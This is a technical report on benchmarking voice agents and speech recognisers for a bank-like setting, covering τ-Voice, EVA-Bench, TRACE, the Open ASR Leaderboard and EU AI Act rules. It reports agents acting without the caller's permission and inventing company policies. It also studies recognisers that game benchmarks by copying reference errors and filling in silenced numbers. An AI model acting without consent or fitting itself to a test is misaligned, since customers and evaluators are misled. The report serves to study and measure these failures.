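GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, but this isn't a matched comparison, because GPT-5 is a different model and can reason for a long time before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model without this extra reasoning, completed 54%, only three points more than Grok did by voice in clean calls. Weaker reasoning therefore probably explains much of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5, and better speech recognition wouldn't fix that.

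Grok has a small lead overall, but the results differ widely between tasks. In clean calls, GPT-Realtime completed 71% of the shop's tasks and Grok 48%, so a shop that chose by the overall average would pick the system that completed fewer of its tasks. For the telecoms company, GPT-Realtime completed 28% and Grok 58%.

### The effects of noise, accent and turn-taking

To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues repeated the 114 shop tasks with one group of difficulties at a time.

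| Shop tasks completed | Gemini Live 2.5 | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Grok | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and lost audio | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but nearly all of the loss came from two of the three systems. Grok lost 18 points and Gemini lost 1.

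The effects of noise are too small to be sure of. GPT-Realtime scored 71% on clean calls in this table but 67.5% over two pooled runs, which implies about 64% in the other run. Noise lowered scores by only two to four points, less than this difference of about seven points between two runs of the same test. Grok's four-point improvement when callers interrupted is probably also due to chance. The total drop from clean to realistic calls is more certain, since it was statistically significant for all three systems over the two runs.

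The steady background noise was also fairly mild. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, it was much weaker relative to the speech than the noise in CHiME-3's recordings from cafés, buses and streets, so its small effect is little evidence of how well agents would work for callers in such places.

### Measuring turn-taking

An agent can complete a task and still be unpleasant to talk to. Ray and colleagues therefore recorded how each system behaved when the caller finished speaking, interrupted, or made a sound that needed no reply. These are the results for realistic calls:

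| | Gemini Live 2.5 | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied when the caller finished | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Average delay before replying | 1.43 s | 1.39 s | 1.15 s |
| Stopped within two seconds of an interruption | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Interruptions by the agent, per 100 caller turns | 21 | 14 | 84 |
| Correctly kept talking through "mm-hmm" | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Correctly ignored coughs and sneezes | 34% | 5% | 58% |
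| Correctly ignored speech to someone else | 45% | 10% | 21% |

(One passage in the paper names Gemini as the system that interrupted least, but its tables consistently give GPT-Realtime the lowest rate.)

GPT-Realtime stopped for every interruption, but also for almost every "mm-hmm". An agent that stopped whenever it detected sound would get much the same scores, so GPT-Realtime's perfect result for interruptions isn't good evidence that it can recognise them. Testers should always report the two measures together.

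Grok completed the most tasks overall but also interrupted callers most, at 84 times per 100 turns under realistic conditions. It already interrupted 44 times per 100 turns in clean calls, so the realistic conditions worsened an existing problem. A bank that looked only at completed tasks would miss this, and many of its customers would probably hang up.

Stopping promptly is also only the first part of recovering from an interruption. Negi and colleagues point out that an agent can stop talking without stopping an action it has already started. If a caller says "no, wait" during a transfer, the bank has to check whether the money was sent, whether the agent reported this correctly, and whether the agent could continue with the rest of the request.

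### Why the calls failed

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls. The calls came from tasks on which voice systems did worse than text models, or worse in realistic conditions than in clean ones. The table shows what the reviewers judged to be the first serious error in each call.

| First serious error | Text models succeeded, most voice systems failed in clean calls | Most voice systems succeeded in clean calls, failed in realistic ones |
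|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing did the most harm during the security check. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and they couldn't do anything else until they found the account. This may explain why an accent can cut the completion rate sharply, since one wrong letter can make the whole call fail. The effect might be smaller at a bank that identifies callers by their phone number.

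The simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures (15%). Among tasks that failed in clean calls, it caused 21%. These failures still counted against the agents, so the published scores are probably somewhat too low.

### The pass criteria in EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios from an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department and a company's IT help desk. Seven of the systems were cascades, three were speech-to-speech, and two were hybrids that took in audio directly but used a separate synthesiser to speak.

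EVA-Bench has two pass marks, one for accuracy and one for the caller's experience. Each mark has three conditions, and a call has to meet all three to earn it.

| Pass mark | Condition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The final database matches the correct one exactly |
| Accuracy | The agent commits no serious breach of its instructions and invents nothing important |
| Accuracy | At least 95% of the scored turns have no error in the spoken audio |
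| Experience | The agent's timing averages at least 0.8 out of 1 |
| Experience | The agent does not seriously or repeatedly stall, backtrack or repeat itself |
| Experience | Replies average at least 2 out of 3 for brevity |

Ordinary code checks the database and the timing, and AI models judge the rest. A reply gets full marks for timing if it starts between half a second and two seconds after the caller finishes, and no marks if it starts after three and a half seconds. If the agent has to use a tool, those upper limits rise to three and five seconds. People in conversation typically leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns, but no system came close to that, so the limits are based on what current systems can do.

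No system passed more than half of its calls on both marks. These are the results for four of them:

| System | Task completed | Accuracy passed | Experience passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 47% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 47% | 29% | 59% |
| Cascade with Scribe v2.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 49% | 2% |
| Cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 | 61% | 50% | 1% |

GPT-Realtime left the database in the correct state after 74% of calls but passed only 47% for accuracy. In more than a third of the calls that left the database correct, it made another mistake. Common problems across all the systems included making changes without the caller's permission and inventing company policies. For a bank, a correct transfer that the customer never approved is a serious failure, but a database check alone would count it as a success.

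The cascades' very low experience scores come mostly from slow replies. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and none of the usual time-saving techniques, such as starting to speak before a tool has finished, so a well-tuned cascade should do better. Some cascades also stopped responding, which is worse than being slow. The one with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 failed to finish 36% of its calls, nearly always for this reason, and in most of those cases the caller's last turn had fewer than five words. "Yes, that's correct" is a typical example. Very short replies are hard for recognisers too, so a bank should test them in whole calls as well as in separate clips.

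### Checking the simulated caller

If a simulated caller doesn't name the payee for a bank transfer, the agent can't complete the transfer, and the tester may wrongly blame the agent. Bogavelli and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the caller a decision tree that specifies, for example, when to accept or refuse an earlier flight. After each call, one AI model checks whether the caller followed its instructions, and another checks whether the synthetic voice said the important details correctly. Before scoring, they rerun any call that fails either check.

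In tests of four systems, 12% of calls needed a rerun, almost always because of the caller's behaviour. The most common mistake was hanging up too early, which occurred in 64% of the calls flagged for caller behaviour. For example, a caller might give the last piece of information and immediately hang up, leaving the agent no time to act.

Rerunning calls in which the simulated caller makes mistakes is clearly better than leaving those mistakes in the scores, as τ-Voice does. But it could introduce a smaller bias if a confusing agent makes the caller more likely to make mistakes, because the reruns would remove some of that agent's worst conversations.

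### One success or five

The same agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore ran each scenario five times and reported three measures. The most lenient, pass@k, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the k attempts succeeds. The other two are:

pass@1 = successful attempts / all attempts

pass^k = average over tasks of (the task's success rate)^k

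Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Two invented bank agents show the difference:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest |
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 0.6^5 = 7.8% | 60% |

If a customer asks Agent A for the same transfer five times, there is a 92% chance that at least one will fail. Agent B fails just as often overall, but its failures are predictable, so the bank could find the tasks it can't do and send those calls to staff. That would make B far more useful.

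In EVA-Bench, GPT-Realtime-1.5 had an accuracy pass@1 of 47% and a pass^5 of 28%, where pass^5 requires all five attempts to succeed. The cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 scored 50% and 22%. Each figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so it is unclear which system is better on either measure.

The pass^5 figures are also likely to be too high, because EVA-Bench raises each scenario's observed success rate to the fifth power. A scenario that succeeds four times out of five contributes 0.8^5, or 33%, even though the agent failed one of the five attempts. For Agent A, whose true pass^5 is 7.8%, this method would give about 19% on average with five attempts per task. Counting the share of scenarios in which all five attempts succeeded would avoid the bias.

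#### How much scores vary between attempts

Bogavelli and colleagues examined why scores varied in tests of four systems. For task completion, 53% to 67% of the variation came from differences between attempts at the same scenario, and the rest came from some scenarios being harder than others. For the measures scored by AI models, they had the models score the same calls three times. Disagreement between those scores accounted for 6% to 38% of the variation, always less than the differences between attempts did.

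They attribute the variation between attempts to the agents. Some of it must come from the simulated caller, since its language model produces different wording each time. Giving the agents a fixed set of recorded opening requests would help separate the two sources, at least for the start of the call.

Repeated attempts also make an average score more reliable. The range of possible task completion scores for a system was about 8.5 points wide with one attempt per scenario and 3.4 points wide with three. Both ranges were calculated by drawing attempts from the same five runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

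### French accents and café noise

Bogavelli and colleagues ran the robustness tests on 90 of the scenarios, with three attempts each. They gave the caller a French-accented voice, added coffee-shop noise, or did both. The table shows the change in task completion in percentage points.

| | French accent | Café noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cascades, average | −10.2 | −10.4 | −18.4 |
| Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 | −14.4 | −19.9 | −31.4 |
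| Nova-3 and GPT-5.4-mini | −12.1 | −18.7 | −31.3 |
| Scribe v2.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Three speech-to-speech systems, average | −0.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2 |

The two cascades that share the recogniser Nova-3 lost almost the same amount in every condition, although one has a much stronger language model. This suggests the recogniser caused most of the loss. The cascade with Scribe, which captured critical values best, was about as robust as the speech-to-speech systems. A bank with a fragile cascade might therefore solve much of the problem by replacing only its recogniser.

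Noise mainly affected the speech-to-speech systems' timing and conversational flow. In café noise, the share of calls in which GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on experience fell by 23 percentage points, four times as much as its task completion. With the French accent added, the drop was 11.5 points. An accent is unlikely to make a noisy call easier, so the smaller drop may be due to chance, or the French-accented voices may have been easier to pick out from the noise for some other reason.

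### Why the two benchmarks disagree about accents

In τ-Voice, accents cut the average completion rate of three speech-to-speech systems by ten points. In EVA-Bench, a French accent had almost no effect on three such systems. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which was tested in both, lost 11 points in τ-Voice and gained four in EVA-Bench.

The averages differ partly because the two tests included different models. Grok accounts for more than half of the total loss in τ-Voice, and EVA-Bench doesn't include it. The tests used different versions of Gemini, but an accent lowered each version's score by only about one point.

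For GPT-Realtime-1.5, the callers are a likely explanation. The clean calls in τ-Voice use two American characters. The accent condition replaces them with five others, who also differ in age, mood, speaking speed and recording quality. One is a Bengali man who speaks slowly and sounds far from the phone, and another is a hurried, annoyed man from Senegal with a French accent. A third is a woman in her eighties whose description mentions no foreign accent. Bogavelli and colleagues rightly criticise this design, because it can't show whether a system had trouble with the accent or with the distance from the phone.

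Their own test keeps the caller's personality the same, but it has a similar weakness. They couldn't find the same voice with and without a French accent, so they used different voices, and the result may partly reflect differences in how clear the voices are. They also tested only one accent, and a French accent may be easier for these models than a Bengali or Sichuan one.

The tasks also differ. The accent figures in τ-Voice come only from calls to a shop where callers identify themselves by name or email, while EVA-Bench's scenarios cover three other kinds of service and involve many codes and numbers. Publishing the τ-Voice results separately for each character would let readers compare the Senegalese caller with EVA-Bench's French-accented callers.

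Neither result supports a general claim about how speech-to-speech systems handle accents, which would require a better-controlled test. A bank could run one with its own customers' accents, using several voices for each accent and the same personality and tasks throughout.

### Reaching the goal without a prohibited action

Comparing databases can miss a mistake that the agent later undoes. TRACE, a method published by Ivry and colleagues in September 2026, also checks what happened during the task. The name stands for its five steps: task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects.

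In one example, a user says, "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street." The tester defines the goal (exactly one active order for that address) and the prohibited actions, which are placing a wrong order and ordering before the user has supplied the street number. The tester then replaces "fifteen" with silence in a copy of the recording and runs the same agent on both versions.

The agent's correct action depends on what remains in the audio. It should place the same order as before if the number is noisy but still audible, and ask for it if the number is gone and nothing else reveals it. The tester therefore has to listen to the altered recording before deciding what counts as correct.

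Ivry and colleagues describe five possible calls:

| What happens | Goal reached | Prohibited action | Success | Extra user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number audible, agent places the right order | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Number audible, agent places a wrong order, then replaces it when the user objects | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Number missing, agent asks and then places the right order | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
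| Number missing, agent asks but the user gives up | No | No | No | 1 |
| Number missing, agent guesses correctly | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

The distinction matters even more for a bank. If an agent sends Anna £50 instead of £15, then takes it back and sends the right amount, the balances may end up right, but the customer has had a fright and Anna might have spent the money.

Testers can then compare the scores for several recordings between conditions. In an invented example with ten recordings, the agent reaches the goal in all ten original calls and in eight of the calls with the number removed. It succeeds without a prohibited action in nine of the original calls and six of the altered ones, and the average number of extra user turns rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody has yet tested the method on real agents.

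#### Clarification and recovery

To recover from bad audio, an agent has to ask a good question, understand the answer and use it. Ivry and colleagues count a recovery as complete only when the agent uses the new information to continue the task. In their invented example, that happens in six of eight attempts, or 75%.

The recovery rate leaves out calls in which nobody tried to fix the problem, including the two in which the agent guessed. An agent that usually guesses and asks only in the easiest cases could therefore have a perfect rate. Testers should publish the rate with the number of prohibited actions.

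The example also makes recovery easier than on a real call, because the user's answer has no added noise. On a bad line, the answer to "How much would you like to send?" will often be as unclear as the original request. A bank should apply the same noise to the whole call. It could also use the method to compare ways of asking, such as asking only for the amount versus asking the caller to repeat everything.

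### Simulated and real callers

A simulated caller can make the same request hundreds of times, under any noise, without tiring human testers or risking real money. It is well suited to comparing two versions of an agent, because any bias in the simulation affects both scores similarly. It is less suited to predicting how many real calls will succeed.

Some features of the simulated callers make the tests too easy. Ray and colleagues describe theirs as more patient than real users, with a perfect memory. It also receives the agent's words as text, so it understands them even when the agent's speech is unclear. The caller in EVA-Bench has to listen to the agent's audio, but it rarely interrupts and probably hesitates less than people do. Both callers use synthetic voices, which are often easier to recognise than real ones.

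Other features make the tests harder than real calls. In τ-Voice, the caller is instructed to begin vaguely and give each detail only when the agent asks for it, whereas many customers who ring a bank have their account number ready. It is therefore hard to tell whether the published completion rates are too high or too low for real calls.

Seven reviewers checked 50 simulated airline calls for Bogavelli and colleagues. They judged that the callers in all 50 said plausible things, sounded human and kept to their goals. This is good evidence that each call is realistic, but not that the mix of behaviour across calls matches that of real customers, who may shout, mumble, change their minds or hand the phone to a child.

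The most direct check would be to give volunteers the simulated callers' goals, have them call the same agent, and compare completion rates. Ray and colleagues list studies with human users as future work. A bank could start with about a hundred calls. At a completion rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, small enough to reveal a large gap between simulated and real callers.

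### Newer voice models

Neither benchmark tests newer systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live-1, so the low completion rates may understate what voice agents can do now.

Negi and colleagues reported in September 2026 that NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open speech-to-speech model that can use tools, scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary ones. But it got the tools and all of their values right in only 33.0% of cases. An agent like this would often identify that a caller wanted to make a transfer but get the amount or the payee wrong. The researchers didn't check what the tool calls did to any outside database.

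Negi and colleagues also report on a 2026 system that, like GPT-Live, separates conversation from reasoning. It completed 57.3% of the tasks in EVA-Bench, fewer than GPT-Realtime-1.5. The simulated caller received this system's replies as text, which made the test slightly easier than the standard version.

Neither report describes the state of the task after an interruption. Callers can't interrupt the NemotronLabs model while a tool is running. This is an important case for a bank to test, because a caller who hears "Sending fifty pounds to Anna" may have only a second or two to object.

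## Public test suites and leaderboards

Researchers and companies have published many tests that a bank can use before it builds its own. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* (2026) presents Voice of India, which compares thirteen recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted phone speech in 15 languages. It scores them with a version of WER that accepts several spellings of a word. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested multilingual recognisers on 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects. The table lists these two with the other main suites.

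| Suite | What varies | Main scores | Languages | Voices | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Robust Bench | Noise, echo, processing, attacks, accents | WER degradation | Mainly English | Real and synthetic | Completed tasks |
| WildASR | Echo, phone lines, age, accent, short and mixed speech | Error rate, hallucinations | English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Real | Noise over the words, tasks |
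| AfriSpeech-MultiBench | African accents, subject, silence | WER | English | Real | Graded noise, tasks |
| GigaSpeechBench | Accent, dialect, age | WER or CER | English, Chinese | Real | Matched conditions, tasks |
| AppTek Call-Center Dialogues | Accent, how software divides calls | WER | English | Real, role-played | Graded noise, tasks |
| Voice of India | Region, age, gender | WER with spelling variants | 15 languages | Real | Tasks |
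| ML-SUPERB 2.0 challenge | Language, accent, dialect | CER, naming the language | 149 languages | Real | Graded noise, tasks |
| Voice Code Bench | Type of value spoken | Entity accuracy, WER | English | Real | Whether an agent uses the value correctly |
| Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | Type of disfluency | Tool calls, timing | English | Real, acted | Fluent versions of the same requests |
| τ-Voice | Noise, accent, interruptions | Final database, turn-taking | English | Synthetic | Real callers |
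| EVA-Bench | Café noise, French accent | Final database, spoken accuracy, timing | English | Synthetic | Real callers, other accents |

Most of the suites that use real voices score only the transcript, and the two that run whole calls use synthetic voices. A bank could not use any single suite to find out how well an agent will serve its Scottish customers on a bad line.

### How the Open ASR Leaderboard works

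Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs the best-known public ranking of speech recognisers. Srivastav and colleagues describe its three tracks as of 27 March 2026. The main track uses English clips of up to about 30 seconds from eight test sets. Two contain audiobooks, and the other six contain meetings, earnings calls, other financial meetings, TED talks, European Parliament speeches, and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The second track uses longer English recordings, and the third uses read speech in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

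Before scoring, both texts go through a program based on Whisper's normaliser. The main ranking then uses a plain average:

average WER = (WER on set 1 + … + WER on set 8) / 8

Every set has the same weight, whatever its size. Three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings, and the two audiobook sets make up a quarter of the score. The recorded meetings, the only entirely spontaneous set, make up an eighth.

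Developers who want to add a system submit their scripts and results, and Hugging Face checks the results by running the scripts. It also measures speed by dividing the length of the audio by the time taken to transcribe it. The test processes up to 64 recordings at once, so this figure is more useful to a company with an archive to transcribe than to a bank that needs a quick reply on a live call.

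Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced about 30 hours of private English recordings in May. Two data suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI, provided six sets of read speech and five of conversation, in five accents. The private average combines each supplier's sets first and then gives the two suppliers equal weight. The leaderboard also reports separate averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. Hugging Face publishes no score for any single private set, so that developers can't optimize for one supplier or accent. The default ranking still uses only public data, but readers can include the private sets and see how much each system's rank changes.

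The American and non-American averages aren't a fair test of accent because three of the five American sets released in May are conversational, but only two of the six non-American sets are. If a recogniser had a WER of 4% on read speech and 12% on conversation, regardless of accent, its average would be 8.8% on the American sets and 6.7% on the others, so it would wrongly appear to handle American accents worse.

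The leaderboard has since added two more accents, which Bezzam (2026) announced in November in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. In December, Voice Code Bench joined the English results, where Zhong and Bezzam report entity accuracy alongside WER. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes sets of Hindi and Indian English from 4,888 speakers.

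These additions partly answer the complaint in *Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* that global leaderboards leave out good regional tests. The paper blames a lack of independent governance and conflict-of-interest policies, which new datasets don't fix. For example, three Nvidia employees co-wrote the Open ASR Leaderboard's paper, and Nvidia had 18 models in the ranking. The scoring scripts are public, so outsiders can check the calculations, but the choice of datasets is harder to audit.

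### What an average conceals

If a recogniser's error rate on recorded meetings rose by four points, its leaderboard average would rise by only half a point. A bank can avoid this problem by checking the results for individual datasets, which the leaderboard also shows for its public sets.

An average also can't reveal a weakness on speech that the test leaves out. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues reported an average WER of 6.4% for Whisper large-v3 on long recordings. By March 2026 it was 11.2%. The number of datasets across the whole benchmark had risen from 11 to 12, and the new one was probably CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers. If the results on the other three long-form sets stayed the same, Whisper's WER on CORAAL would be about 25%. By the same calculation, Nvidia's Parakeet CTC 1.1B would have a WER of about 32% there, although the two models'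 averages were only a quarter of a percentage point apart in November.

Overall scores can also hide differences between models within a single dataset. On the new Indian English set, Bezzam and colleagues found that models with almost identical overall scores differed substantially depending on the speakers' region.

The ML-SUPERB 2.0 challenge includes uneven performance in its scoring. Two of its six measures are the average error on a system's 15 worst languages and the spread of its errors across languages. Chen and colleagues rank the systems on each measure and average the ranks, because averaging the raw scores gave different orders depending on how they grouped the measures. Averaging ranks discards the size of the gaps between systems, so a system that narrowly comes second gets the same rank as one that comes second by 20 points.

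### Leaderboard rank and robustness

Ranking high on a general leaderboard doesn't guarantee that a model is robust. For example, Canary ranked only fifth on Speech Robust Bench for non-adversarial difficulties while it led the Open ASR Leaderboard.

Newer models show similar reversals. In March 2026, Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 had a leaderboard average of 6.05%, against 7.44% for Whisper large-v3, but Whisper did better on two of the tests in AfriSpeech-MultiBench, read speech and silence. The full Whisper large-v3 and its faster "turbo" version were only 0.4 points apart on the leaderboard, yet the turbo version did far worse in de Groot and colleagues' tests in noisy Dutch buildings. The leaderboard figures are for English, so the Dutch result doesn't directly contradict them, but a buyer could not have predicted it from the ranking.

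The top ten systems in March had average word error rates (WERs) between 5.42% and 6.05%, and a single difficult condition can easily change a system's WER by more than that 0.63-point gap. The leaderboard's main track also doesn't test recognisers on graded levels of noise or echo, or on audio that arrives live in short pieces. In May, Hugging Face said it was looking into evaluations under noisy conditions.

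More accurate recognisers tend to be more robust, so a bank can reasonably use the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between the shortlisted systems.

### Recognisers that follow the reference instead of the audio

A model can also score well in ways that don't help callers. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark optimisation as a gain that comes from quirks of a particular test rather than from better transcription. The paper tests 11 open models for this, using three kinds of recording in which the audio alone doesn't justify the reference transcript.

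The first probe uses mistakes in the reference transcripts. Those for VoxPopuli, the leaderboard's set of European Parliament speeches, often omit a speaker's opening "Thank you, Mr President", so a recogniser that correctly transcribes these words loses points. To find such mistakes, the references were compared with the output of four recognisers, and the differences on which all four agreed were kept. Tests of one of those four used the other three. This gave 1,113 suspected mistakes in 745 clips. In a subset that was checked, human annotators had marked 93% of the suspected mistakes, so the method seems sound. The score is the share of mistakes that a model reproduces.

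For the second probe, the researchers silenced a number, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and counted how often the model wrote it anyway. A model might guess a number from the rest of the sentence, so they also calculated how much the remaining audio helped:

audio lift = [ln P(number | audio with the number silenced) − ln P(number | complete silence)] / characters in the number

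In both cases the model gets the surrounding words as text. A positive lift doesn't prove benchmark optimisation, because the rest of the audio may contain legitimate clues. Having a different voice read the same sentence gives better evidence. For Cohere's recogniser, Transcribe, the lift was 1.52 in the original recordings and 0.54 with a stock synthetic voice. For a two-digit number, that difference would make the correct number about seven times as probable in the original voice. Whisper's lift was higher with the synthetic voice, so poor synthesis probably doesn't explain Transcribe's drop.

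The third probe uses words with two acceptable spellings. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech always has "Mister", though they sound the same. A model's score is the lower of the rates at which it matches each dataset's spelling. A model that always writes "Mister" scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 50%. Six of the 11 models scored clearly above 50%, so they must have used the sound of the recording to tell which dataset it came from. Eight exceeded 50% on pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", which both occur within LibriSpeech. Switching spellings would not harm a bank using the model, but it shows that a model can adapt its output to a particular test.

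#### Which models did it

The table gives the share of suspected reference mistakes that each model reproduced. For the middle column, the researchers added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip. The last column uses parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after training had ended for all the models.

| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli plus conversation | New parliamentary speech |
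|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3% | 4% | 14% |
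| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The first six models also have the lowest WER on VoxPopuli. They almost never transcribed the opening "Thank you, Mr President" from the whole clip, but they usually did when the researchers cut the audio down to those words. They could therefore recognise the phrase, and something in the rest of the recording led them to leave it out.

The middle column supports this. Adding unrelated speech to the end of a clip shouldn't change how a model transcribes the beginning, but it greatly reduced the effect in five of the six models. The reverse also worked to some extent. When Lebryk and colleagues added VoxPopuli audio to synthetic copies of new speakers' voices, the share of mistakes that the same five models reproduced was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than with other audio added.

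On the new recordings, the rates for four of the six models fell by 6 to 18 points, as expected if they had adapted to the old test. Phi-4's rate didn't fall, and Kimi-Audio's rose from 3% to 14%. The rates on new speech may partly reflect errors in finding the mistakes, so the evidence that Phi-4 adapted to the old test comes mainly from the other experiments. The evidence from the silenced numbers is strongest for Cohere's model, which filled in 18.5% of them on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on matching new speech. The difference was small for most of the other models.

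About 3% of the words in the VoxPopuli references are suspect. By a rough calculation, a model that reproduces 30% of those mistakes instead of 2% gains about 0.8 points on VoxPopuli, or 0.1 points on the average of eight sets. That could change the order of the top three systems in March, which were 0.1 points apart. It would explain very little of Cohere's two-point lead over Whisper, unless the model also reproduces reference mistakes on the other datasets.

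The cause is still unknown. In Hugging Face's version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the six models did not reproduce mistakes more often for those speakers than for the others (22% against 26%). Lebryk and colleagues note that most of the affected models were trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR was trained on 40 million. They did not test commercial services, but anyone could run the first two probes on a vendor's system because those probes need only audio and transcripts.

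#### Whether noise or echo removes the effect

Adding noise to a familiar test doesn't reliably make it equivalent to a new one. With white noise at an SNR of 10 dB, the share of mistakes reproduced fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen, from 17% to 4% for Parakeet and from 20% to 7% for Higgs. Cohere's model reproduced 29% with or without the noise, and 26% with room echo. Granite and Phi-4 also continued to reproduce mistakes under both conditions.

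Faulty reference transcripts can distort a matched comparison. When noise stops Canary-Qwen from copying their mistakes, its transcripts become more faithful in those places, but its WER against the references rises by about 0.6 points. A tester would probably conclude that the noise had damaged recognition. Correcting the references before the test would avoid this error.

### New, hidden and private test sets

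Newly recorded speech is the simplest remedy. For their comparison, Lebryk and colleagues collected new parliamentary speeches, as well as audiobooks by 14 readers who had only recently begun recording. This is fairly easy when a public source keeps producing speech with transcripts. However, the new parliamentary transcripts also leave out opening courtesies, so a new recording doesn't guarantee a better reference transcript. The new speakers may also be easier or harder to understand than the old ones, which makes progress difficult to track. Once the recordings are public, developers can train the next models on them.

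Organisers can instead keep the test set hidden and run the systems themselves. In the ML-SUPERB 2.0 challenge, teams uploaded their models to a server, which ran them without an internet connection and returned only the final scores. Teams had no access to the test audio, the reference transcripts or their own systems' output, and didn't know which accents the test included. This makes it very hard to tune a system to the test, but it also makes it hard for teams to learn from their systems' mistakes.

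The method also limits who can take part. Models had to fit in about 46 GB of graphics memory, and the ban on internet access excluded commercial services that keep their models private. Only three teams entered, and they submitted five systems. The accented speech came from 13 existing collections, and teams could train on almost anything, so some may have unknowingly trained on the test recordings. Chen and colleagues have since named the collections, which makes the test set less secure for another contest. The results for individual accents are also uncertain because the test included only ten minutes of speech per accent.

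The Open ASR Leaderboard can test commercial services on its private sets, but each test sends the audio to the company's servers. The two suppliers of the recordings also have a conflict of interest because they sell speech data to the companies under test, as the researcher Wei Chu pointed out in a comment on the announcement. Hugging Face has asked the suppliers not to sell these recordings, but admits that similar data could still help a model. Using two suppliers reduces this advantage. The secrecy also prevents buyers, such as banks, from looking up the result for British conversation.

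The Indian sets are a useful compromise because they have public and private parts with different speakers. If the two parts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public part than on the private part has probably adapted to the public one. Researchers can still check the public recordings for mistakes.

A bank's own private set can match its callers, phone lines and payees' names better than any public test. Lebryk and colleagues recommend that developers report results mainly on non-public sets, though their employer, Hume AI, has an interest in this because some of them built a benchmark. A private set costs money to record and transcribe, and outsiders can't check its references or scoring. Even a secret test becomes less reliable if the bank keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error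 with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best score will then overstate that version's performance by about 0.9 points. The bank can avoid this by reserving some speakers for testing only the version it has chosen.

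## Reporting standards and what a report should state

A bank's private test may suit its callers better than any public benchmark, but outsiders can judge the test only from what the bank reports about it. As of December 2026, European law will soon require some developers to declare accuracy figures, and standards bodies are drafting test methods. None of the rules and tools described here sets a maximum word error rate (WER) or specifies which accents to test.

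### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

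Article 15 doesn't name a metric. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, which leaves much room for argument. That article alone might not stop a developer from declaring only a WER on clean audiobooks. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. For a speech recogniser, noise and accent are obvious candidates.

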